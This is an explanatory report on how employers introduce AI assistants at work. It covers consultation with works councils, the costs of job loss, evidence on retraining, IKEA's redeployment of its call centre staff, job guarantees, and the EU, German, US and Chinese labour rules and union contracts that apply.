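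heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports a further benefit from the survey, that employees complain less about more intense work where management involves the works council early. But the interviewers asked managers and council members, not ordinary employees. A council member who negotiated the introduction of a system may be inclined to think it went well.

*Making Artificial Intelligence Work at Work* (Gemmano, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 168 Italian office workers whose jobs had changed because of AI. Those who said their employer had informed, consulted and trained staff were more satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of 0.33) and rated their own performance higher (0.28). Differences in how employers introduced AI were therefore associated with about 11 percent of the variation in satisfaction and 8 percent of the variation in self-rated performance.

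The study combines information, consultation and training in a single score, so it can't show whether consultation matters separately. It also collected all its answers at one time, and people who like their job may remember their employer's conduct more kindly. A feeling that the work was meaningful accounted for part of the link, but not among employees with less favourable views of AI. If this is right, these practices do least for the people an employer most needs to persuade.

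In an OECD survey, nearly two thirds of managers who use software that directs work were concerned about its effects on workers. Their most common concern was that nobody is clearly accountable when a decision is wrong. The OECD recommends consulting workers before introducing these tools. The survey supports that advice only indirectly, since it doesn't show that consultation solves the problems managers see.

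The comparison is even harder when researchers choose unusually cooperative companies. For example, Kirov, Pero and colleagues studied 24 companies in six European countries, all of which already had employee representatives and ways for staff to take part directly. A willing employer can learn from such cases how to proceed, but researchers can't use them to predict what would happen at a firm where managers and staff distrust each other. Researchers on the Oxford project plan to combine official company records with new surveys of employers, which should show whether works councils affect the kind of AI that firms adopt. A large employer could run an even better test by introducing the same assistant in many departments and choosing at random which ones consult their staff first.

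### Is the delay worth it?

Employers often object that consultation takes too long. Martin Krzywdzinski, who led the German survey, told heise online that it may occasionally slow things down but that he considers the time well spent. In the robot study, plants with works councils were about as likely as others to adopt robots. This suggests works councils don't block technology, though it doesn't show how much they delay it.

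A simple calculation shows when a delay pays for itself in output. Suppose an assistant saves each employee two hours a week and consultation postpones it by 13 weeks. The firm loses 26 hours per employee. If consultation leads to a better design that saves 10 percent more time, the firm gains 0.2 hours a week and needs 130 weeks to catch up. In general:

weeks to catch up = weeks of delay ÷ proportional improvement

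With an improvement of 50 percent, the firm would catch up in 26 weeks. Since firms may replace an AI tool within a year or two, higher output alone will seldom justify a long negotiation over each one. That is a good reason to agree on general rules once, as Telekom did. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) similarly advises employers to involve works councils early and to write agreements for categories of AI use rather than particular products. It also warns that a bad agreement can tie a company to terms that are hard to uphold.

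The calculation leaves out mistakes that consultation might have prevented. If Meta had consulted employees, for example, it would probably have learned of their objections to keystroke recording before announcing the plan. The calculation also leaves out benefits to workers, such as less monitoring, which may justify a delay even if the firm never recovers the hours.

### People without a vote

Works councils represent the employees who elect them, not job applicants. Among the plants that installed robots in the robot study, those with works councils hired significantly fewer new people around the time of installation than those without. Total employment changed similarly in both groups, so the works councils seem to have affected who held the jobs more than how many jobs there were.

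That was good for a 57-year-old machine operator who might not have found another job, but worse for a young person who would otherwise have been hired, although younger workers in the study moved to new jobs fairly easily. The trade-off could be less favourable with AI, because employers have already reduced junior hiring in some exposed occupations. A works council that protects current staff could reduce it further if the employer has no other way to save money.

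Worker representation can also exclude contractors. A council elected by Klarna's own staff, for example, would not have represented the outside agents whose work the company's AI assistant took over.

Works councils have a reason to care about newcomers, since experienced staff need trained colleagues to share the work and eventually replace them. The councils could ask for a minimum number of trainee posts when they negotiate over an AI assistant. Employers could also consult recent recruits and contractors, because they are most likely to notice when the tasks that beginners learn from have disappeared.

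## Do retraining, redeployment and job guarantees protect workers?

Moving employees to other work before they lose their jobs probably protects them best, but the employer must have other work to offer. Retraining after a layoff raises some people's earnings, mainly when employers are short of staff. Job guarantees protect the people a firm already employs, but the firm often hires fewer new people as a result.

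### What a lost job costs

Many people who lose a job find another and lose little, but long-serving employees who lose theirs in a mass layoff usually do much worse. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, a classic American study by the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, found that when such employees left struggling firms, their long-term losses averaged 25 percent of earnings a year. Even those who found work at similar firms had substantial losses.

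In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used more than 30 years of US Social Security records to estimate the total earnings loss for men who lost jobs they had held for at least three years in mass layoffs at larger employers. Losing a job in an average year cut the present value of these men's earnings by 11 percent. With future pay discounted at 5 percent a year, a man who would have earned $60,000 a year for another 20 years loses about $82,000 in present value, or 1.4 years' wages. The loss is roughly twice as large in recessions as in expansions.

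Earnings losses after a layoff also differ between countries. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to official records from seven European countries. Five years after a mass layoff, workers in Denmark and Sweden earned about 10 percent less than before, and those in Italy, Spain and Portugal about 30 percent less, according to a summary by VATT, the Finnish institute that took part (*Study*, 2022). The gap is mainly because about one in five of the southern European workers still had no job, compared with one in twenty in Denmark and Sweden.

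People who lose their jobs to technology seem to fare worse than other laid-off workers. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers lack the skills that new jobs in their old occupation require, so they move to occupations where their existing skills are still useful but the pay is lower. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports a similar result from Goldman Sachs economists who tracked more than 20,000 Americans. Over ten years, the real earnings of people displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. The losses were about half as large among young, college-educated and urban workers.

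None of these estimates concerns AI assistants, and an experienced accountant may recover more easily than a steelworker did in 1982. But as a rough standard, a remedy for a long-serving employee has to make up for about a tenth of earnings over many years, and more in a recession.

### Short courses and new occupations

Employers use "retraining" to mean both a course in using an AI assistant and training for another occupation. *How IKEA is navigating AI literacy in a world without instructions* (2025), by Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, describes courses the company is developing for about 160,000 employees. Courses like these help people use AI in their present jobs and may keep them from falling behind colleagues, but they are little help if the firm no longer needs those jobs. An employer that says it has "trained" thousands of people for AI may not have prepared many of them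 for different work.

Most of the evaluations cover training for a new job, and most of the people in them were already unemployed. In the best American experiment, between 2011 and 2013, the research firm Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 public job centres to three levels of help. One group got only the basic services open to everyone, a second also got intensive help from staff, and a third could get funding for training as well.

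Help from staff raised job seekers' earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over the follow-up period, or 7 to 20 percent, depending on the data source, Mathematica reports. Offering training as well had no visible benefit after 30 months. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) calls that result inconclusive because the groups differed little in how many people enrolled in training. If the offer persuades only 10 more people in every 100 to train, and training adds $3,000 to each trainee's earnings, the group's average rises by just $300, which an experiment can easily miss.

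### Can people from exposed jobs retrain?

Recent research is more encouraging. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people who trained through the main US federal programme between 2012 and 2023. The researchers matched each of about 108,000 trainees with someone who had left the programme in the same year but had received only help with finding a job. Each pair came from the same broad occupation, had similar exposure to AI, and matched as closely as possible on age, education, income and location.

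Trainees from the half of occupations more exposed to AI, including many customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, earned about $1,470 (roughly 14 percent) more per quarter than the workers they were matched with. Their gain was about a quarter smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained only about $1,040 per quarter. Hyman and colleagues found in a newer version, with data through 2024, that the gain for people from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mostly because they moved into less exposed occupations.

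The 14 percent gain doesn't show that training cancels the 11 percent loss, because Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with other job seekers rather than with people who had kept their jobs, and followed them for only three quarters. Their main sample includes only people who found work, though adding the rest barely changed the result. Someone who signs up for months of training may also be more determined than a matched job seeker of the same age and education who doesn't.

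The state of the economy probably explains part of the difference from the experiment. Mathematica's job seekers enrolled while unemployment was still high after the financial crisis, whereas Hyman and colleagues found most of their gains in recent years, when employers were struggling to hire. A certificate may be enough to get someone hired when there are few other applicants. If so, the $3,000 figure is too high for 2026, when people from exposed occupations are taking longer to find work, and far too high for a recession.

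The kind of job people move to also matters. Customer service representatives often became truck drivers or movers. AI assistants can't do those jobs, but self-driving trucks might replace drivers, and older workers may be unable to do the lifting. Paralegals mostly moved into work that is more exposed to AI, such as processing insurance claims, so they may have to retrain again within a few years.

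*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) covers everyone in the federal programme, including those who only got help with their job search. In more than 23 million records, 45 percent of participants with adequate data returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. Most ended up in work about as routine as before. These results don't contradict Hyman and colleagues, because only about 5 percent of participants received any retraining. The study also measured how routine the work was rather than its exposure to AI.

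Employer-led programmes had the best results, especially apprenticeships, where trainees have a job from the start. Part of the advantage could be that apprentices may be the most promising applicants. But apprenticeships made up only 2 percent of the programme's training in 2023–24, and less than 10 percent was paid training on the job.

In June 2026 AI companies backed a $500 million plan to retrain American workers, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers* (2026). Hale (2026), in *'Changing jobs no longer means financial ruin'*, names the initiative as RAISE US and quotes Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, who complains that the country has a technology strategy but no "people strategy". By Jacobs and Canedy's figures, the federal programme already spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for around 200,000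 people, or $2,500 each. The same sum would train far fewer people for occupations that take a year or more to learn.

Older workers gain least from retraining and have fewer working years left to benefit from it. Wage insurance may suit them better. It pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the gap between their old and new wages, which makes it easier to accept a job quickly. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that an American scheme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade raised both employment and long-term earnings.

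### What happened to IKEA's call centre staff

An employer can avoid most of these losses by moving people before their jobs disappear. The best-known case is Ingka, which in 2021 introduced a chatbot called Billie to answer routine questions, such as when a store opens, and retrained about 8,500 call centre employees over two years. Zillman (2026) visited one of the centres for *Inside Ikea’s big bet on humans in the age of AI* and reports that some staff now handle complicated complaints while others help customers design rooms and sell them the furniture. Staff took courses in planning software and running design conversations, and one employee in Sheffield spent two weeks at a "kitchen school".

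The main facts come from the company, in Ingka Group's *AI and Remote Selling bring IKEA design expertise to the many* (2023) and a Reuters interview reported in RTÉ's *IKEA to hand 'run-of-the-mill' customer queries to AI bot Billie*. Neither the interview nor Zillman's article reports workers' pay before or after the move. The case therefore shows that a large group of workers kept their jobs and took on more skilled work, but not that they earned more.

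IKEA's chatbot, Billie, is very unlikely to have replaced 8,500 people, though people who share the story online often assume it did. State of AI's *IKEA Really Did Retrain 8,500 Workers Instead of Firing Them* (2026) compares those posts with Ingka's own figures, which show that Billie resolved about 3.2 million enquiries in its first two years and saved nearly €13 million. If each enquiry would have taken an employee ten minutes, that is about 530,000 hours, or the work of about 160 full-time staff over the two years. The saving comes to about €1,500 per retrained employee. Ingka was mostly expanding its sales by phone and video, and the chatbot freed some of the staff time needed to do it.

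Other retailers may find Ingka's retraining hard to copy because Ingka had more work than its staff could handle, and the staff already knew the products. Calls had risen to as much as three times their normal level during the pandemic, when customers who could no longer visit the stores ordered online. A retailer with a flat number of calls could give its staff the same training and have no customers for them to advise. Ingka is also privately owned, so it doesn't have to explain the cost of a slow project to stock market investors.

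The new jobs have lasted so far. The centres sold €1.25 billion of goods in the last financial year, up from €1.08 billion, and Ingka's job cuts this spring didn't affect them. Eurofound, the EU agency that records large restructurings, lists 800 office jobs in those cuts, and Zillman reports that the company attributed none of them to AI. But remote sales are about 3 percent of revenue, and Ingka wanted them to reach 10 percent by 2028. Billie can now help 74 percent of the customers who use it, up from 47 percent in its first two years. Ingka's chief digital officer did not rule out future layoffs, but he thought the economy was a likelier cause than AI.

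### Promises not to lay anyone off

Some employers go further and promise that nobody will lose their job. *No layoffs in 101 years* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes Torani, an American maker of flavoured syrups that is introducing AI and has never laid anyone off. Such a record makes a promise believable, and staff who trust the promise have less reason to hide how they use AI or to withhold what they know. But the record is weak evidence that promises save jobs, because a company that never needed to cut staff would have the same record without making a promise.

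How much a job guarantee protects workers depends on its wording. An employer that rules out layoffs "because of AI" can still lay people off and give another reason, which outsiders can seldom disprove. A promise to keep everyone employed may still allow the firm to move people to worse jobs or a distant office. The most useful promises cover all compulsory layoffs for a stated number of years and protect pay when someone changes roles. Employers can fairly object that nobody can predict sales five years ahead, and that keeping too many staff in a slump may endanger all their jobs. They can address this by promising two or three years at a time, or by allowing exceptions for a fall in sales that staff can check.

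A large employer can cut many jobs without breaking a job guarantee. In December 2024 the carmaker Volkswagen and the union IG Metall agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 with no compulsory layoffs. The plan had little to do with AI. Volkswagen relies mainly on early retirement and voluntary departures, and also agreed to reduce its apprentice intake from 1,400 a year to 600.

### Who pays when a firm shrinks through departures

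Suppose a department of 100 people needs only 80 once it has an AI assistant, and 10 percent of its staff leave each year. If it stops hiring, it will have 81 people after two years (100 × 0.9²) without dismissing anyone. The people who lose out are the 20 or so it would normally have hired in that time, though nobody can identify them. Many would have been young, since beginners apply for jobs more often than mid-career workers do. The same thing seems to have happened across exposed occupations in the United States, where firms have cut junior hiring more than they have cut existing staff.

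There is a reasonable case for protecting current staff even if employers hire fewer new people. A 55-year-old who loses a job of 20 years usually loses more, and has less time to recover, than a 23-year-old who has to apply elsewhere. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone exchanges between the world wars. Automatic switching eliminated most operator jobs, many of which had been held by young women. Ten years later, women who had been operators when their exchange changed over were more likely than others to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Younger women entering the job market were about as likely to be employed as before, because secretarial and restaurant jobs were growing.

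Hiring freezes do more harm if every employer in a field stops hiring at once. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated from college in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first and took up to ten years to catch up. A freeze confined to office jobs should do less harm than a general recession, but someone who trained for those jobs may have few good alternatives.

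An employer can reduce the harm by shrinking more slowly. If the department hires four juniors a year instead of none, it reaches 80 people after about four years instead of two, and trains 16 newcomers in that time. Meanwhile, the employer pays wages to people it doesn't strictly need. Departures are also hard to plan around, because they may come from teams that are already short of staff, and the people who leave first are often those with the best offers elsewhere. When jobs are scarce, or when a guarantee makes staying more attractive, fewer people leave and the reduction takes longer.

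### How fast to introduce the assistant

A phased introduction gives an employer time to find out how much work the assistant saves. The firm starts with one team, measures errors and rework as well as speed, and decides on staff numbers only after several months of results. It can then match any job cuts to the number of staff it expects to leave anyway, or retrain people for other jobs before making cuts.

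Firms that cut jobs before they have such results may have to undo some of the cuts. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that 55 percent of employers regret job cuts they made for AI, according to the research company Forrester. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower wages. *Replacing workers with AI?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a forecast from its competitor Gartner that by 2029 firms will rehire 30 percent of the people they laid off because of AI, at a much higher cost. The forecasts differ on whether rehiring will be cheap or expensive, and both companies sell advice to worried managers. If Forrester is right, a reversal does little for the original employees, because their jobs may have moved to another country or may pay less.

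Delaying job cuts does not always protect workers, though. Employers tend to put off layoffs until recessions, when losing a job does roughly twice as much damage. A firm that knows it will need fewer people does less harm by shrinking gradually while other employers are hiring than by keeping everyone until sales fall. Telling staff about the plan early also helps, because they can look for work while good jobs are still available elsewhere.

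### Sharing the time saved

The firm still has to decide what to do with the time an AI assistant saves. For example, if ten people each work 40 hours a week and an assistant saves 10 percent of their time, the team can do the same work in 360 hours instead of 400.

| Use of the saved time | People | Hours each per week | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut one post | 9 | 40 | Unchanged |
| Shorten the week at the same pay | 10 | 36 | Unchanged |
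| Produce more | 10 | 40 | +11% |
| Split the saving | 10 | 38 | +6% |

If a firm uses the time AI saves to cut a job, its owners keep the saved salary or its customers get lower prices. If it shortens the week from 40 hours to 36 at the same weekly pay, each employee gains four hours and their hourly pay rises by 11 percent. If it produces more, staff benefit only if customers buy the extra output and the firm shares some of the proceeds with them.

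Competition makes it harder for a firm to shorten the working week instead of cutting jobs. If it keeps ten people on full pay to do work that a rival does with nine, its labour costs are 11 percent higher. It can afford this more easily if labour is a small part of its costs, or if shorter hours help it keep people who are expensive to replace.

Trials of a four-day week suggest that employers can sometimes cut hours without cutting pay, though the trials did not test AI. In Britain, 61 organisations with about 2,900 employees did this for six months in 2022, and 56 of them continued afterwards. Revenue held up among those that supplied figures, and fewer employees quit. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) compared 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their normal hours. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose among employees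 on the shorter week, and the benefits were greater for people whose hours fell more. But the employers had volunteered, so most presumably expected to succeed. Workplaces that must stay open, such as hospital wards and some shops, also can't make up the time by holding fewer meetings.

AI alone doesn't yet save most offices enough time for a four-day week, which requires a saving of 20 percent, or eight hours. Nationally, AI saves an estimated 2.2 percent of all working hours, or about 53 minutes per worker per week. Heavy users save more, but an employer that gives time off only to them will have to justify it to staff who use AI less. A more practical start would be a few extra days off a year for everyone, with a fixed workload so that new tasks don't fill the time.

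There is less evidence on higher pay. In Denmark, people who used chatbots at work earned no more as a result, even when they reported large time savings, so staff can't count on getting a share of the gains. Klarna promised employees that some of the gains from AI would go into their pay. In November 2025 the Guardian reported that its average compensation had risen from $126,000 to $203,000 in three years, while its workforce had fallen by almost half. Some of that increase may come from raises, but an average also rises when lower-paid people leave. If half of a firm's staff earn $80,000 and half earn $172,000, the average is $126,000. If the lower-paid half leaves, the average rises to $172,000 without anyone getting a raise.

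## What do laws and union contracts require of employers?

Employers may generally use AI to do work that people did, but in some countries they must first inform staff, negotiate with them or pay them. A German employer usually needs its works council's consent to introduce a company-wide assistant. An American employer usually has to give notice only of a large layoff, and rarely has to report whether AI was the reason. In China, a court and an arbitration panel have each ruled that replacing an employee with AI did not justify the dismissal. Union contracts add some protection, but few cover AI in detail.

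### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. If the system helps make decisions about people, the employer must tell those people too. The Act does not require the employer to get anyone's agreement.

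Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and staff monitoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The duties will not cover a system that was on the market before the cut-off date unless its design changes significantly.

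Employers' duty to support staff's knowledge of AI already applies, and it covers any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, weakened that duty. Employers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The regulation's preamble describes the stricter duty as a burden, particularly for smaller firms. A short course on using the firm's assistant would probably meet the new requirement. The duty does not cover training staff for other work if the assistant takes over their jobs.

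Some other protections are already in force. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Older EU directives require larger employers to inform and consult staff representatives about collective redundancies and major changes in how work is organised, whether or not AI is involved. Countries can also go further than the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that employers in Spain must inform employees' representatives about the algorithms they use, while employers in Portugal must inform each affected worker.

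### Why an office chatbot often falls outside the high-risk rules

The EU AI Act classifies workplace AI by its purpose, not by how much work it can do. A system is high-risk if it is meant to recruit people, to decide on their terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate them. The reason given in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 57*) is that such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods. An assistant that drafts letters and summarises documents has none of these purposes, even if it lets the firm cut half the jobs in a department. The high-risk rules therefore do much more to protect workers from unfair decisions by software than from being replaced by it.

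In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI, with examples. The cases in the table come from the Commission's website, except the last, which comes from a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026).

| What the system does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants and ranks them for recruiters | Yes | It shapes who gets the job, even if a person decides |
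| Assigns shifts based on punctuality and ratings | Yes | It affects pay and prospects |
| Answers new employees' questions about company policy | Usually not | It would be if it fed into performance reviews |
| Warns the employee in charge about parcels on the wrong route | No | It helps staff without evaluating them |
| Tidies the wording of promotion reports after the decision | No | It only improves work that a person has finished |

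It is harder to tell whether a general-purpose assistant counts as high-risk, because it can do almost any of these tasks. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it does if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. One line in the terms of service excluding these uses is not enough if the advertising promotes the product for recruitment. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers this standard hard to meet, since many AI companies market their products to personnel departments. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

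An employer can also make an assistant high-risk by changing its purpose. If the maker has clearly excluded personnel decisions but a manager sets the assistant up to rank employees for redundancy, the firm may take on the maker's legal duties as well as its own. The maker's duties include technical documentation and risk management, which few employers could handle. A dashboard that scores employees by how they use the assistant could cause the same problem. Faegre Drinker reads the draft as covering systematic evaluation of workers even when it doesn't directly affect their pay or hours.

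### Introducing a company-wide chatbot in Germany

German law gives employees more influence, and gives it earlier, if they have elected a works council. Suppose an insurer wants to give all 2,000 of its employees an assistant that is accessed through company accounts and connected to their email and files.

The insurer must tell the works council about its plans while it is still making them. The Works Constitution Act, which sets out the councils' rights, has mentioned AI explicitly since 2021. Management must discuss the likely effects on employees with the council early enough to take its suggestions into account. An employer that withholds the information can be fined, but only up to €10,000.

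The council can then bring in an outside expert at the insurer's expense. For most subjects it would have to show that it needs one, but for AI the law assumes it does. The council and the insurer still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

The council's strongest right is over monitoring. The employer needs its consent for any technical system "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this to any system that could do so. In practice that covers nearly all workplace AI, as the employers' association Südwesttextil notes in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025). The law firm CMS, in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which records employees' behaviour when it writes meeting minutes that show who said what. The insurer's assistant would also log what each employee asks it, so the insurer needs an agreement with the council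 before it starts using the assistant.

If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can't block the assistant indefinitely, but it can usually go to court to stop an employer from introducing it without the council's agreement or a committee decision. An agreement might let the firm store logs for 30 days to investigate security breaches but forbid managers to use them in performance reviews.

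Employers do not always need the works council's consent. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that wanted to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used it in a web browser through their own accounts, so the employer could not monitor them or see what they typed. The insurer couldn't rely on that ruling because it would control the accounts. The ruling also gives employers a reason to leave staff on private accounts, where confidential data is harder to protect, because they can then avoid a negotiation.

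The council also has a say in the guidelines an employer uses to select people for jobs, transfers or dismissal, including guidelines that AI applies. An assistant that answers questions and drafts text would not normally trigger this right, according to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), but a tool that filters employees for redundancy could.

The council has less power over whether the assistant replaces people. If the assistant changes employees' tasks so much that they lack the skills to do them, the council can insist on training. If it leads to large job cuts or a fundamental change in working methods, the council can negotiate over the plan and force the employer to agree on compensation, but it can't forbid the cuts. German courts generally treat automation as the employer's decision. When a dismissed employee sues, the courts check whether the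 job has really gone, whether another post was free and whether the employer chose fairly whom to dismiss.

### Layoff notices and AI laws in the United States

American law gives most workers no say over whether their employer introduces AI, and most employers can dismiss people for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory. The main protection is the WARN Act, a federal law that requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A layoff normally counts as "mass" if it affects at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third or more of the staff there.

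Job losses from AI can easily stay below those thresholds. An office of 600 could dismiss 150 people without notice, as long as it did not shut a whole unit. Where junior jobs have disappeared, most firms seem to have stopped hiring, which never requires notice. Even when federal notice is required, it doesn't have to mention AI.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
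| WARN Act (federal) | 60 days' notice of large layoffs | In force |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Quarterly reports on jobs cut, left unfilled or created because of AI | A bill, introduced in November 2025 |
| New York's layoff notice | Asks whether automation contributed to the layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| Illinois amendment to its Human Rights Act | Telling workers when AI is used in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | In force since January 2026 |
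| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice before software largely replaces human judgement in such decisions, and sometimes a right to opt out | Employers must comply from January 2027 |
| California's "No Robo Bosses Act" | A human review before discipline or dismissal | The governor vetoed the first version in October 2025 |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the federal reporting bill, which would cover listed companies and federal agencies. Its reports would include posts that employers decide not to fill, so they could reveal hiring freezes, which the WARN Act and counts of announced layoffs both miss.

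New York's experience suggests that employers would often leave such a question blank. In the first year or so after the state added its checkbox, no employer ticked it, though Amazon was among those announcing layoffs there. Some may have had good reason, since AI is rarely the only cause of layoffs. But ticking the box invites bad publicity, and the state can't easily show that a company should have ticked it. Hawley and Warner's bill would face the same difficulty.

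The state laws on automated decisions, like the EU's high-risk rules, cover software used in decisions about employees and applicants, not software that takes over their work. An Illinois company must tell staff if AI helps decide who gets promoted, but not if an AI assistant starts writing the reports they used to write. The state laws may also face court challenges, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

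### Two Chinese rulings on dismissal

Employers in China need a legal ground to dismiss someone who has done nothing wrong. One such ground is a "major change in objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to carry out, if the employer and worker can't agree on new terms. Several employers have argued that AI is such a change.

A map company in Beijing used this argument. It had employed a data collector since July 2009 to gather map data by hand. In early 2024 it switched entirely to automated collection with AI and dismissed the collector. The arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt the technology and could not pass the risk of that choice on to the employee. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Beijing's labour bureau published the case in December 2025 as one of the year's ten typical disputes. Such lists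 show other employers and arbitrators how the authorities expect them to apply the law.

A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case it published in April 2026. After AI language models took over the work of an employee named Zhou, his company offered him a lower-level job that cut his pay from 25,000 yuan a month to 15,000. When Zhou refused, the company dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration. The company sued, lost and appealed, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision. The court found that the company was neither shrinking nor in difficulty, and that the contract could have continued. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (OPB, 2026) reports that legal scholars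 welcomed the ruling as a sign that labour rights would be protected while the government urges industry to adopt AI.

In a separate statement, reported by Fortune, the court declared that companies can't unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress. That goes further than Chinese law, which allows redundancies after a "major technological innovation" if they affect at least 20 people or a tenth of the staff, and if the employer has first tried to change their contracts. The employer must also consult the union or the staff and report its plan to the authorities. In both rulings, the employer had dismissed one person without going through this process, and rulings in China do not formally bind other courts.

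The rulings mainly make such dismissals more expensive. Severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners, and it doubles if the dismissal is unlawful. An employee unlawfully dismissed after ten years would get 20 months' pay instead of ten, or could ask for the job back. An employer that expects to save the whole salary for many years may still find that worth paying, but the risk of losing in court gives it a reason to offer a comparable job or retraining first.

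### What four American union contracts provide

Union contracts can cover what American law leaves out. In Hollywood, the Writers Guild of America won its first AI terms after a strike in 2023. Under the contract, AI can't count as a writer, so a studio can't use an AI-written draft to reduce a person's credit or pay. Studios can't make writers use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent.

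The contract's best protection for jobs may be its minimum staffing rule, which doesn't mention AI. DLA Piper (2023) reports that for most series, studios must hire at least three writer-producers, who are more senior members, and additional writers depending on the number of episodes. A studio that saves time with AI therefore can't shrink the team below this minimum. The rule does not apply if one writer or writing team writes every episode.

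The successor contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to a summary by the WGA, the writers' union, it keeps the 2023 terms and also requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, but the summary mentions no right to payment or to refuse. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the summary fairly light on AI. The union's priority in 2026 was its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million more over the four years. In return for gains like these, writers accepted mostly unchanged AI terms.

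The other three contracts cover very different jobs. The Communications Workers of America represents game testers at ZeniMax, a studio Microsoft owns. Its NewsGuild branch represents journalists at the news organisation Politico. The Culinary Union represents tens of thousands of housekeepers, cooks, servers and other hotel and casino staff in Las Vegas. It signed five-year contracts with the largest casino companies in late 2023.

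| Contract | Notice | What the employer can't do | Retraining and severance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | When a script comes from AI, or when a studio licenses scripts for AI training | Make writers use AI, or credit AI as a writer | None specific to AI |
| ZeniMax game testers | When AI may affect members' work | Refuse to bargain over the effects | Left to bargaining |
| Politico journalists | 60 days before AI that substantially affects their jobs | Use AI to gather news without human oversight | Left to bargaining |
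| Las Vegas hotel and casino staff | Six months before technology that affects jobs | Refuse to bargain over the technology | Free training, and $2,000 per year of service for those laid off |

The contracts differ because each group has different things to protect. Writers and journalists bargained over who does the creative work and who is responsible for it, because their names appear on it. Hotel staff can't expect to stop a casino from installing check-in kiosks, so they bargained for time, training and money.

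The Las Vegas severance is the most concrete promise, but it covers only part of what a worker may lose. Someone with ten years' service gets $20,000. Davis and von Wachter's estimates imply a loss of $82,000 for a man laid off from a long-held job paying $60,000, about four times that amount. Six months' notice may be worth as much as the severance to someone who uses it to find another job.

### How well the rules are enforced

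The clearest test of an AI clause so far is at Politico. In 2024 the company published AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and it later gave paying subscribers an AI tool that produced policy reports. The union filed a grievance, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by failing to give notice or ensure human oversight. The ruling showed that the clause was enforceable, but it came more than a year after the summaries appeared.

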